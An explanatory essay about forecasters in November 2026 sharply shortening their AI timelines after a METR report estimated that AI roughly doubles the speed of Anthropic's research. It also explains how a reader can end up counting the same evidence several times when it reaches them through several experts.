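The November revisions were large. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) quotes Lifland as moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. By 19 November the revisions had reached the general press. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported experts' views that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

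METR's report was the largest single influence on Lifland and his colleagues. It contained new data from models that Anthropic had not released, but Anthropic had already published similar estimates. Zvi points out that Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae adds that the company's report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included the newer models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so someone who had believed Anthropic's figures had little reason to move their dates by years.

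Some of the information was new only to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

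The outside check was real evidence for people who distrusted Anthropic's numbers, even though Anthropic had withheld much of the data behind it. It was less informative about how long the acceleration would last. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that it wasn't confident of this and that its understanding had changed several times during the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration never happened.

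Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, as writing in March that AI was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 expectations, and that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years. By mid-November, Christiano thought there was about a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow governments would exist within a year. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」*, a Japanese news page, reports that he based this on both METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Those results were new since March, though answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check.

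Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), he said in November that Christiano had estimated perhaps 18 months in his lectures, which Hinton found terrifying. Hinton's alarm adds little evidence beyond Christiano's estimate, though it can be sensible to defer to a colleague who has studied a question more closely.

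A reader who hears from Lifland, Christiano and Hinton can easily count the same report three times. If METR's findings are twice as likely on Nadia's fast view as on her slow one, they should raise her probability for the fast view from 30% to 46%. If she treated each man's reaction as independent evidence of that strength, she would multiply her odds by eight and reach 77%. The right answer is probably somewhat above 46%, since Christiano also had the mathematics to consider and all three know things that Nadia doesn't.

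Mowshowitz thought many of these revisions were overdue and asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. The published figures support his view on the speed-up itself. He changed his own forecast only slightly, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worried that others were now revising theirs too far.
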